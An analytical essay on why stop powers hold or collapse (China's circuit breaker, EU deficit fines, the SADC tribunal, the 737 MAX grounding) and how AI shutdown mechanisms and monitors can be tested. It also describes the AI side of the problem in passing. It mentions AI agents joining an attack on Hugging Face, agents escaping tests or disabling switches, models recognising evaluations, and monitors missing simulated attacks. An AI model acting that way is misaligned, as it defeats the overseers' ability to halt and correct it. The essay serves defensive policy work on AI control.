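A market-wide circuit breaker halts all share trading when prices move too far in one day. China introduced one in January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 per cent, it stopped for the rest of the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5 per cent. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the loss reached 7 per cent seven minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday the same thing happened, but the loss reached 7 per cent only one minute after the halt, according to *China's regulators change rules* (Kohlmann, 2016). The whole session lasted half an hour. That afternoon China's securities regulator suspended the breaker from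 the next day because "the negative effects are bigger than the positive ones". BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, adds that the regulator admitted the breaker had made prices more volatile.

In February the government removed the regulator's chairman, Xiao Gang. Bangkok Post's *China removes stock regulator after market meltdown* quotes an analyst who thought somebody had to take responsibility for the breaker. But Xiao had also presided over the 2015 crash, in which the market was at one point down 43 per cent (Groden, 2016, *Top Chinese Securities Regulator Steps Down*), so the breaker may have been only part of the reason for his removal.

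### The magnet effect

Traders had long suspected that a circuit breaker's threshold attracts prices like a magnet, because people who expect a halt sell before it begins. Chen and his co-authors built a model in which this can happen even if nobody panics.

Their model has two groups of investors. The optimists think shares are worth more than the pessimists do, so they borrow money to buy them. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell and repay their loans if prices fall. During a halt they can't sell, and bad news could leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to pay off their loans before the halt begins, by selling shares at a price the pessimists will accept.

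Suppose the optimists value a share at 100 and the pessimists at 80, and the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth. In an open market, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the two values, 98. When the halt begins, the price is 80, however little the pessimists own. If they had owned half the wealth, the price would have fallen only from 90 to 80. This is why the breaker disturbs prices more when pessimists are scarcer, a result that surprised Chen and his co-authors.

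In the model, optimists anticipate the trading halt and start selling as the price nears the threshold. Their sales push the price closer to it, so the circuit breaker makes a halt more likely. But it also makes very large price swings within a day less common, which could spare some investors from forced sales.

The evidence mostly fits the model. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues tested it on American share futures in the published version of their paper (2024). According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the data ran from 2013 to 2020, and prices became more volatile at an accelerating rate as the market neared the threshold. Falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so the acceleration is better evidence than the rise in volatility itself. In China, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group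 of shares that had their own daily price limits. On one measure, the pull towards a share's upper limit grew sixfold as the index came within 3 per cent of the breaker's threshold.

Nobody knows how much of the fall on 7 January the breaker caused, because investors also had other reasons to sell. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end, and China had just let its currency weaken.

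This case doesn't quite fit the three-part test for collapse, because no official cut either halt short. The regulator instead gave up the power, probably rightly, since the thresholds were too tight for such a volatile market. Each investor only had to sell a little earlier than usual for the rule to fail, without organising or even objecting to it.

### Why the American breaker survived

The United States introduced its circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares had fallen by more than 20 per cent in one day the previous October. The breaker first halted trading at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, for half an hour, when the Dow was down 350 points. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and at 3:30 p.m. a loss of 550 points closed the market early.

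Chen and colleagues put the first fall at 4.54 per cent, which implies that the second threshold was about 7.1 per cent. The American thresholds of 1997 were therefore almost the same as the Chinese ones of 2016, and both markets hit the second threshold soon after reopening. But the American market settled the next day, and regulators revised the rule instead of dropping it.

They replaced points with percentages, because a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. With the Dow at half its 1997 level, a 350-point fall would have been about 9 per cent. They also set the thresholds much higher. Today a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500, a broader index, halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

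American regulators could treat the 1997 halt as an isolated event in nine years, but the Chinese breaker had closed the market on two of its first four days, and more closures seemed likely. Kohlmann cites an estimate that the breaker would have halted trading 20 times in the last quarter of 2015, while BOFIT gives the same figure for the summer. Either way, that is about one trading day in three. The Chinese regulator could have made this count before launching the breaker, though it would probably have been too low, because past prices came from a market in which nobody was selling to avoid a halt.

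The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and regulators kept it. But Hui Chen told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before those halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them. A stop power can therefore remain in place after repeated use even if it has done little good.

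### Europe's deficit procedure

EU treaties require governments to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output. Under the rules in 2003, if a government exceeded this limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could recommend action to the Council, where national finance ministers vote. The Council first made recommendations to the government. It could then give the government formal notice to cut its deficit, and could eventually fine it. France faced a fine of up to €3 billion, according to DW.

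The Council declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. In the autumn, the Commission concluded that neither country had done enough and asked the Council to give both notice, the last step before sanctions. The treaty required two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned, as the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) records. France and Germany could still vote on each other's cases.

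On 25 November 2003, France and Germany supported each other in the votes, which are listed in a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*. Under the voting weights of the time, the eurozone countries other than France had 60 votes, and the Commission needed 40 of them to give France notice. Six countries with 30 votes supported the Commission, so Germany's 10 would have made exactly 40. France's 10 votes would have done the same in Germany's case. Italy, which also voted against the Commission, expected its own deficit to be close to the limit the following year.

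The ministers then adopted "conclusions" that suspended both procedures in return for promises to bring the deficits below 3 per cent by 2005. In its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, the European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" to the credibility of the EU's institutions.

France and Germany had a case too. The Commission had already agreed that both could have until 2005, and the two sides differed by only 0.2 per cent of national output on how much each country should improve its underlying budget in 2004. German officials pointed out that the Commission had approved their measures in May and that the economy had worsened since. They refused to accept the formal notice, which they regarded as punishment for doing the right thing. Davies (2003) recalls that the Commission's own president, Romano Prodi, had called the rules "stupid" the year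 before.

#### A court victory and a looser rule

The Commission sued the Council. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's conclusions, because the Council had suspended the procedures on grounds that the rules didn't allow and had changed its earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. The court refused the Commission's request to annul the failed votes as well, because a vote that falls short of a majority isn't a decision. The Council could therefore lawfully block a penalty by doing nothing. That December the Commission itself ended the French and German cases, according to EUSA Review's *The EMU Stability and Growth Pact* (2005).

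Before 2005, a country could usually excuse a deficit above the limit as the result of a severe downturn only if its economy had shrunk by at least 2 per cent in a year, or by 0.75 per cent with further evidence. That year the member governments changed the rules so that any shrinkage, or a long period of very slow growth, might be enough. They also extended the time for responding to a recommendation from four months to six. The ECB's *The Reform of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2005) accepted that rules better suited to each country might improve budget planning, but the bank had advised against loosening the penalty procedure.

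This case comes close to a collapse. The deficits remained, the prospect of sanctions provoked the resistance, and the Commission was left weaker. The case is unusual because the Council, which could impose penalties, was made up of governments that might one day face them. These governments may have been protecting themselves more than yielding to pressure.

#### The automatic fine that nobody paid

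A 2011 law was intended to fix the voting problem. Under *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, once the Council had found that a eurozone country had taken no effective action, the Commission had to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of national output. The fine then took effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days, so two large countries could no longer block it by themselves.

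In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action. But the Commission could recommend reducing or cancelling a fine, and *The second death of the Stability Pact* (Gros, 2016) describes how it recommended cancelling both on 27 July. The Council agreed on 8 August to impose no fines (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Excessive deficit procedure*, 2016). The new rule had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, so the important decision moved to the Commission, which then backed down. No country had paid such a fine by then, according to *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* (auf dem Brinke, 2016).

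The procedure still exists. Since 2024 the maximum fine has been 0.05 per cent of national output, payable every six months until the country acts, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*. The Council opened a case against Bulgaria in July 2026. By mid-2026, nine older cases, including those of France and Italy, were on hold because the Commission judged that the governments were taking effective action, as The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny* reports.

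### A court that ruled against a member

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, set up a tribunal where private citizens could sue their governments. In October 2007 Mike Campbell, a Zimbabwean farmer, challenged the seizure of his mango and citrus farm, according to Human Rights Watch (2011). On 28 November 2008 the tribunal ruled for Campbell and 78 others. The judges found that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to its courts and discriminated against them because of their race, according to De Rebus, a South African law journal.

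Zimbabwe refused to comply and disputed the Tribunal's right to exist. The Tribunal could not enforce its orders, so it referred the matter to the SADC Summit, made up of the members' heads of state and government. Zimbabwe's president belonged to the Summit, and his colleagues presumably knew that the Tribunal might rule against them next.

In August 2010 the Summit barred the Tribunal from hearing new cases during a six-month review, and declined to renew the terms of six judges. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Southern African leaders keep rights tribunal suspended* reports that the review concluded SADC had set the court up properly, but the suspension continued after extensive lobbying by Zimbabwe. The review also found the suspension itself unlawful (Centre for Human Rights, 2017). IAReporter's *Southern African governments move to rein in international tribunal* reports that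 at a summit in May 2011 the leaders decided not to replace judges whose terms ended. In 2014 they adopted a new protocol under which only states could bring cases, so a farmer like Campbell could no longer sue.

This case meets all three parts of the test for collapse. Zimbabwe never accepted the ruling, it campaigned against the court because of that ruling, and the court stopped working. But the collapse wasn't complete. Zimbabwe's influence at the Summit didn't extend to South African judges, and *The Rise and Fall of the Tribunal* (de Wet, 2013) explains that the farmers got the ruling enforced in South Africa.

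### Two orders from safety regulators

The US Interior Department's first drilling moratorium, issued on 28 May 2010, lasted until a court blocked it on 22 June. The department issued a second on 12 July, which defined the rigs by their equipment instead of water depth but covered mostly the same ones. It lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, after writing new safety rules. Companies had to show that they met those rules before drilling again, and the department didn't approve the first new permit for the kind of drilling it had stopped until the end of February 2011.

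The oil companies' court victory made the department give better reasons, but it didn't get their rigs back to work. The department could issue another order within three weeks because it still had its legal powers and the president's support. The OpenAI board lacked the time and allies to try again.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, although Boeing lost billions of dollars and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Boeing hoped to have the aircraft flying again by the end of 2019. That December, the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that this schedule was unrealistic. Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg within two weeks, and the grounding lasted until November 2020.

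The FAA had unusually strong support for keeping the Boeing 737 MAX grounded. Two crashes had killed 346 people, and regulators in China and the European Union had grounded the plane before the FAA did. Lifting the American order early would have put the FAA at odds with those regulators, and the plane would still have been grounded in much of the world.

Congress tightened the rules for approving aircraft in December 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It let them return less than three weeks later, after inspections. This second grounding is good evidence that the first hadn't weakened the FAA.

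### What separates the survivors

| Power | Who bore the cost | Could the target vote? | Known end? | Rules after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's breaker | All investors | No | Yes: 15 minutes or the next day | Suspended |
| EU deficit procedure | Governments | Not on its own case | When the deficit was corrected | Loosened in 2005, tightened in 2011 |
| SADC Tribunal | Zimbabwe's government | It had a seat at the Summit | No | Citizens lost access |
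| Drilling moratorium | Oil companies and Gulf workers | No, but companies could sue | Yes: six months | Reissued; new safety rules |
| US breakers | All investors | No | Yes: usually 15 minutes | Thresholds widened |
| 737 MAX grounding | Boeing and airlines | No | No date, but set repairs | Aircraft approval tightened |

Boeing had a list of repairs to make, which gave it something more useful to do than fight the grounding order. Cost doesn't explain much about why some stops hold and others collapse, because the grounding held even though Boeing lost far more money than France stood to lose. Knowing when a stop will end doesn't explain much either, because investors in China knew exactly when each halt would end, while Boeing had no date.

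Whether the target of a stop or its allies can vote on it matters more. In both treaty cases, the accused government or its allies sat on the body that would decide the penalty, and neither penalty took effect. Nobody the FAA regulated had a vote on the grounding. China's breaker is the exception, since investors had no vote on it either, but it failed because they sold early.

Revising the rules after a stop power is first used can save the power or weaken it, depending on who revises them. American regulators wanted their circuit breaker to work, so they corrected its thresholds. European governments weakened a rule that could be used against them, and southern African leaders weakened a court that could rule against them.

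### What the record leaves out

These six cases are poor evidence of how often stops collapse, because they are well known for their outcomes. According to a guide that Chen and colleagues cite, more than 30 countries had some form of trading halt by 2016. Few people outside finance have heard of any that worked without incident.

Successful threats are even harder to find. By backward induction, a target that expects to lose should give way before the holder has to act, and nobody keeps a list of such cases. Suppose regulators threaten 100 companies with a shutdown. Ninety comply at once, ten resist, and five of those ten get the order reversed. Someone who studied only the contested cases would put the failure rate at 50 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the threats failed.

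But the record also has gaps where regulators never try to use weak powers. Suppose another 100 regulators never threaten anyone because they know they would lose. If they had all tried, 105 of the 200 attempts, more than half, would have failed. The visible cases can therefore make stop authorities look either weaker or stronger than they are, and the size of each gap is unknown.

It is hard to tell whether the deficit procedure works, because a procedure that has never led to a fine might be useless or might work so well that nobody needs fining. In November 2003 German officials claimed that it was working, citing a small extra budget cut that France had just announced. The Council of the EU lists 12 countries whose deficits fell from above the limit to below it between 2013 and 2024, and 13 whose deficits rose from below it to above it. Economic growth could explain many of these changes,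 so the totals don't show whether the threat of a fine had any effect.

A better sample would start with every time a trigger occurred, whatever happened next. For example, researchers could list every aircraft type with a serious known fault and record whether the regulator threatened a grounding, ordered one or did nothing. This sample would still miss faults the regulator never heard about, but it wouldn't depend on which cases became famous.

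### What carries over to AI

The lesson about voting applies most directly. Excluding Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from a vote on his own dismissal would still leave his sister on the board. An international body that voted on penalties for unsafe AI development would have the same weakness as the EU if two members broke the rules at once. Companies' safety policies have a similar weakness when they let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has done so. In the EU, France insisted on equal treatment with Germany, and neither country faced a penalty.

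Anyone writing a trigger for an AI shutdown could repeat China's mistake with the thresholds, but they can check for it by counting how often the trigger would have been met in the past year. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control incident so broadly that the term might cover events that happen every week. An official who acted on all of them would soon lose support, but would have to explain any decision to act on only a few.

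The 737 MAX case shows the value of resumption conditions, which are missing or incomplete in the AI rules that Perez surveyed. Automatic triggers for AI could have the same weakness as Europe's 2011 reform, because officials may still have to decide whether the trigger has occurred.

The magnet effect applies only partly to AI shutdowns. In a stock market, fear of a halt moves the same prices that trigger it. Fear of a shutdown doesn't make an AI model more dangerous, so it doesn't make the shutdown more likely in the same way. But people who expected a model to be withdrawn might rush to use it or, if its weights were public, to download it. A developer whose model was close to a threshold might also put off the test that would show the model had crossed it.

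A trading halt also stops everyone in the market at once, so no firm loses customers to a competitor that stays open. A halt at one AI company would send its users to competitors. That needn't be fatal, since Boeing survived having its aircraft grounded while Airbus's kept flying. But airlines need years to switch manufacturers, while a software company can switch AI models in an afternoon.

The FAA acted after two crashes, which nobody could dispute, and after other regulators had already acted. That was its strongest advantage, and it may be the hardest to reproduce. An official who wants to stop an AI system before a disaster will have test results that the company can contest. The drilling moratorium is the closer comparison, because after one rig blew out, the government halted others that nobody had shown to be unsafe. An order halting every large AI model because one had escaped its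 test environment would invite the same objection in court, and the official would need a narrower order ready to replace it.

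## Technical tests of a shutdown mechanism

An order to shut down an AI system can be upheld on every appeal and still fail because the switch is broken. Drivers learn about faulty brakes quickly because they brake every day, but a shutdown device is idle for nearly all its life, so a broken one can look the same as a working one. For example, an emergency valve that has rusted open lets oil through just as a working valve would, until someone needs to close it. A proof test is a periodic trial of such a device to find hidden faults before an emergency.

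### Two failures at Salem

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, electric power held the control rods above the reactor core. Opening either of two circuit breakers would cut the power and drop the rods, stopping the chain reaction. On 25 February 1983 the protection system of Unit 1 signalled for a shutdown, and neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand.

The next day, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began asking questions. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the plant's owner then re-examined a computer printout and found that both breakers had also failed on 22 February. In a later NRC account, an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, apparently during the 22 February failure, which would explain why nobody noticed it. The owner had restarted the reactor with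 both breakers broken. The NRC fined it $850,000, the largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal triggered only the undervoltage device, a latch that releases when it loses power. The manual switch triggered both that device and a second one, called the shunt trip. Staff had been operating the breakers every week using the shunt trip, but they tested each breaker's undervoltage device only once every two months.

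Breakers on Unit 2 had already failed in August 1982 and January 1983. After the January failure, workers cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage devices on Unit 1, but they didn't follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

The NRC found wear, dirt and poor lubrication, and no sign of preventive maintenance since the breakers were installed. It thought wear from frequent use was the most probable cause. Vibration from repeatedly operating the breakers may also have nicked the latches, so the weekly tests of one device may have helped damage the other.

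That July, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) set out changes for reactors across the country. (An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a disturbance in which automatic shutdown fails.) Before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, owners had to understand its cause and how the safety equipment had responded. That rule would probably have exposed the failure of 22 February. Owners also had to test safety equipment after maintenance. At plants like Salem, the automatic signal now also had to operate the shunt trip, and the NRC's *Issue 75* adds that owners had to test the two devices independently.

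A 1984 rule covers cases where shutdown fails anyway. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, every pressurised-water reactor, the type used at Salem, needs separate equipment that starts emergency cooling water and stops the turbine. Reactors from two other manufacturers also need a second shutdown system, but Salem's Westinghouse reactors do not. In *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the rule too little, too late, because other measures had already reduced the danger.

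### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults appear at a steady rate of λ per hour, and a perfect test every T hours finds and repairs them. The probability that the device is broken t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Averaging this over the interval between tests gives the average probability of failure on demand:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

The chance of a fault during the interval is about λT, and a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average.

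If λ is 2 in a million per hour, testing every year (T = 8,760 hours) gives 0.9 per cent, and testing every five years gives 4.4 per cent.

Most of these tests will reveal no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same fault rate and calculate that an average of about 56 yearly tests pass before one reveals a fault. A manager who cancels the tests after ten clean years has therefore learned very little about whether they are needed. A site with 25 such devices would find a fault about every two years, so companies can learn much faster by pooling their results.

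A second device helps a great deal if its faults are independent of the first's. With yearly tests, the chance that both are broken is (λT)²/3, or about 0.01 per cent. If one fault in ten disables both devices, the chance rises to about 0.1 per cent, almost all of it from the shared faults. Salem's two breakers had the same design and the same poor maintenance. Two ways of halting an AI system could also fail together if engineers need the same login service to use either one.

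Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, reports two calculations from an NRC staff check of how often Salem should test its breakers. Both aimed to keep the system unavailable for no more than 0.003 per cent of the time. The breakers needed testing every 6 days if the pair was treated as a single system, which had failed once in 250 reactor-years, but only every 35 days if they were treated as independent. Houston warned that both models might be grossly oversimplified.

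Houston also thought that weekly tests of the shunt trip might do more harm than good. Staff might forget to return the system to normal afterwards, and during a test a single fault in the control logic could prevent an automatic shutdown.

### Faults that a test can't find

The formula λT/2 assumes that a test finds every fault. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide faults into those a test can reveal and those that stay hidden until an overhaul or a real emergency. If tests reveal a share c of faults and the device goes L hours without an overhaul, the average probability of failure becomes

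cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

Suppose yearly tests reveal 70 per cent of faults and the rest stay hidden for the device's ten-year life. With the same fault rate as before, the first term is 0.6 per cent and the second is 2.6 per cent, which total about 3.2 per cent. Testing every day would remove almost all of the first term but leave the second unchanged. The second term is an average over ten years, and by the end the chance of a hidden fault is about 5 per cent.

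Industrial operators accept incomplete tests because complete ones are expensive. Closing a shutdown valve fully may mean stopping the plant, so operators often move it only part of the way to check that it isn't stuck. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes a valve that operators can test fully only every four years. Adding a partial test every three months cuts the chance of failure from 3.2 to 1.5 per cent, but even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4 per cent.

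An AI company runs a similar test when it tries its shutdown switch on a dummy account. The test might reveal an expired password, but not whether the switch can close a million sessions at once.

The formulas fit software less well than valves. Code doesn't wear out, and faults mostly enter when engineers change something, so testing after every major change may be more useful than testing on a fixed schedule. The formulas also assume that faults occur independently of emergencies. That assumption fails if an AI agent is looking for weaknesses in the switch, because the agent might both disable the switch and cause the emergency.

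### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs 12 shutdown drills and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 12 successes is (1 − p)¹². This equals 5 per cent when p is 22 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the company can't rule out that its switch fails more than one time in five. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 successful drills.

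Even this assumes the drills are independent and realistic. Twelve drills on one quiet Sunday, with the same engineers and software version, might provide little more evidence than one.

The nuclear industry has far more experience with shutdown systems, but its estimates of how often they fail still have wide margins of error. A 2003 review, the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, found that no reactor's protection system had failed completely since 1984. Its estimates of the failure rate ranged from about 2 to 57 per million times the system is needed, and narrowing them would probably take many more years of data. The estimates came from a model that combined the failure rates of individual components. AI companies could estimate their own failure rates this way by testing each step of a shutdown hundreds of times, though they would still need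 some full tests to find faults in how the steps fit together.

A company learns much more from one failed test than from one successful test. Salem's owner proposed test rules that seemed to allow some failures of the undervoltage device. The NRC's consultant objected that even one failure in a series of trials indicated severe problems, and the NRC agreed that a device that failed once should not be installed.

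### Where an AI service can be halted

The table arranges possible cut-offs by level, as Feldgoise and colleagues do in their work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Control varies by company, so the third column gives only the usual arrangement.

| Level | Example of a halt | Who usually controls it | What it may miss or disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Cut a data centre's main and backup supply | Data centre operator | Stops everything else in the building |
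| Chips and servers | Disconnect chosen machines | Cloud provider, or a developer with its own machines | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Network | Block one address or many connections | Cloud provider or network operator | The system keeps running, cut off |
| Model | Stop serving the model | Developer or cloud platform | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Tools and passwords | Revoke an agent's credentials | Business using the agent | Credentials nobody knew it had |
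| User access | Suspend accounts | Developer or reseller | The developer's own internal use |

The right level depends on the incident. Suspending an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. Feldgoise and colleagues think an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once, with more coordination between the companies that control those measures.

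Cutting a data centre's power can also take down unrelated services, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips away from other important computing. Inspectors could confirm such a shutdown from outside by measuring how much power the site draws.

Some products can stop AI agents at a much finer scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft division. It can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

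Other mechanisms aren't yet developed enough to rely on. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe controls at data centres as technically ready and those built into chips as low in readiness. They think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but they aren't sure anyone could stop one that had spread to personal computers, even by switching off parts of the electricity grid.

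Companies already use some levels of shutdown routinely, such as suspending accounts and retiring old models, so they should notice a fault in those procedures fairly soon. An emergency cut-off for a whole data centre is more like the breakers at Salem, so it needs proof tests more.

### What to measure

Besides a pass or a fail, a useful test records the time from the order to the system's last action, which may come after the control panel shows "stopped". The slowest trial matters as much as the average. Since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to alert staff to dangerous behaviour, according to Axios. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A test could measure how much longer the pause itself takes.

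Testers should also measure what share of the activity stopped, using a source independent of the switch, such as network traffic or power use. A high percentage may not be enough. Perez reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the July incident and that 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping 99 per cent of the agents involved would have left about 12 running.

The effects on other services are harder to measure, because a company may not know who depends on its model. It can ask customers beforehand, halt the model briefly, and record which services fail and whether their backups start. A hospital that finds its backup doesn't work can fix it before a real shutdown.

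A selective stop should cut off one group of users and leave everyone else connected. Testers can choose a group, halt its access, and count the members who remain connected and the outsiders who lose service. A test that used nationality as the group could have shown before June 2026 that Anthropic couldn't separate users that way.

Finally, testers should restart the system and check what happened to unfinished work. An agent halted halfway through a payment might pay twice when it resumes. They should also check that the switch still works, because software, like the equipment Houston worried about, can be left in its test setting.

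These measures cover the halt, but someone first has to notice the danger. Engineers estimate the chance that the whole system fails by adding the chances of failure in the sensor, the control logic and the final device, which is approximately right when all three are small. For AI, the sensor may be the weakest part. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. If a real danger were as hard to detect, improving the switch's failure rate from 4.4 to 0.9 per cent would make little difference.

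### The rule for trading firms

Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union to have a tested kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which makes a selective stop possible. Compliance staff must at all times be able to contact someone with access to the kill function.

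Every year, each firm must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy demand. The tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Senior managers must approve the resulting report. An AI regulator could adopt almost the same test by requiring a company to show that it can halt its systems at twice their highest recent load.

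Testing under the European rule is also partial, because the stress tests must not affect the live trading environment. A fault that exists only in the live system could go undetected in every annual test. The kill function is simpler than an AI shutdown would be. It cancels unexecuted orders, and other traders can continue without them, whereas a hospital may depend on an AI model minute to minute.

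### Published tests of AI shutdowns

No AI developer or cloud provider appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that halted a live AI service and reported how long it took, what kept running and whether the service restarted safely. Companies may run such tests privately, or a published one may have attracted little notice. Published work mostly covers other parts of the problem: Anthropic's trials measured detection, and Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model agrees to stop, but not whether anyone can halt it if it doesn't. Models may also recognise when they are being tested.

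Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain every point at which someone can stop an AI agent. Without published tests, a regulator would struggle to tell whether companies were meeting that duty.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 is the closest thing to a full-scale result. It took under five hours from the government's letter, including the time Anthropic took to read the letter and decide what to do, so the technical halt may have taken only minutes. But this is a single success, and by the same arithmetic as for the 12 drills, it can't rule out a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Anthropic's routine retirement of models is better evidence that it can stop serving one, but is no evidence about cutting the power to a data centre or halting agents that have escaped.

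## Exercises with the people who decide and obey

A shutdown drill run by engineers starts after someone has given the order. It can measure how fast a system halts, but not whether a director would give that order with the biggest customer on the phone, whether staff would carry it out, or whether the model would still be off three days later. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the legal mechanism worked at once, and the trouble came from the people affected by the decision. Testing for that kind of trouble requires exercises that include the people who would give the order, carry it out, or react to it.

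### Stops that people have and don't use

The best figures on hesitation come from aviation. When an approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high, the pilot should "go around", which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only around 3 per cent of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and pilots would continue with about 388 of them.

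Airline pilots are trained and authorised to go around, so Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, looked to psychology to explain why they rarely do. Experience probably plays a part. Nearly all of the 388 landings end safely, and each safe landing gives the pilot another reason to think the rule is too cautious. Pilots may be right about some of these landings. When people break a rule 97 per cent of the time, its limits may be too tight, as China's circuit-breaker thresholds were.

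Many industrial companies give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt any job that looks unsafe. In a 2010 survey of about 2,600 employees by the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, workers said they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Staff at Chevron's Richmond refinery had this authority in 2012, when crews pulled the insulation off a leaking pipe while the unit was still running, and the pipe burst. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, said such schemes can fail because workers think the decision belongs to someone more senior, don't want to hold up the job, or fear punishment. A company director deciding whether to halt an AI model could hesitate for the same reasons, since she can wait for the chair to speak first, knows what a delay costs, and might lose her seat.

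### Two accidents on one escalator

People can also fail to use a stop out of ignorance. Some of the riders who didn't press the stop button at Davis station in February 2026 did try to help the trapped man. Perez notes that two pulled at him briefly before moving on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

Surveillance video of the accident came out in mid-May. The transit authority then ran announcements on station screens that showed riders where the buttons were and told them to press one in an emergency, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. On 31 July a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in the machinery, Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports. This time the rider just ahead pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator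 injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the woman escaped with a hand injury.

The campaign may have made the difference, but two accidents are too few to show that. Riders could have learned the same lesson from news of the death. The July rider was also right next to the accident, whereas the February riders passed on a parallel staircase. In June, passers-by had stopped another escalator and saved somebody from injury, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

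Riders might have pressed the button in both later accidents even without the campaign. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public fights. If escalator riders were already that likely to help before the campaign, there was an 81 per cent chance that someone would press the button in both accidents. On that assumption, the February accident was the unusual one.

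A poster campaign would do little for a company's board. Directors already know they can halt a model, and they may face demands to restart it, which nobody at Davis station was making about the escalator.

### What AI exercises have rehearsed

Most published AI exercises are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis without stopping anything. In June 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia for the first federal exercise of this kind with private companies. The participants, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI system. They practised sharing information and coordinating their response, to help CISA write a guide for real incidents. CISA doesn't mention an order to shut the system down in its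 account of the exercise.

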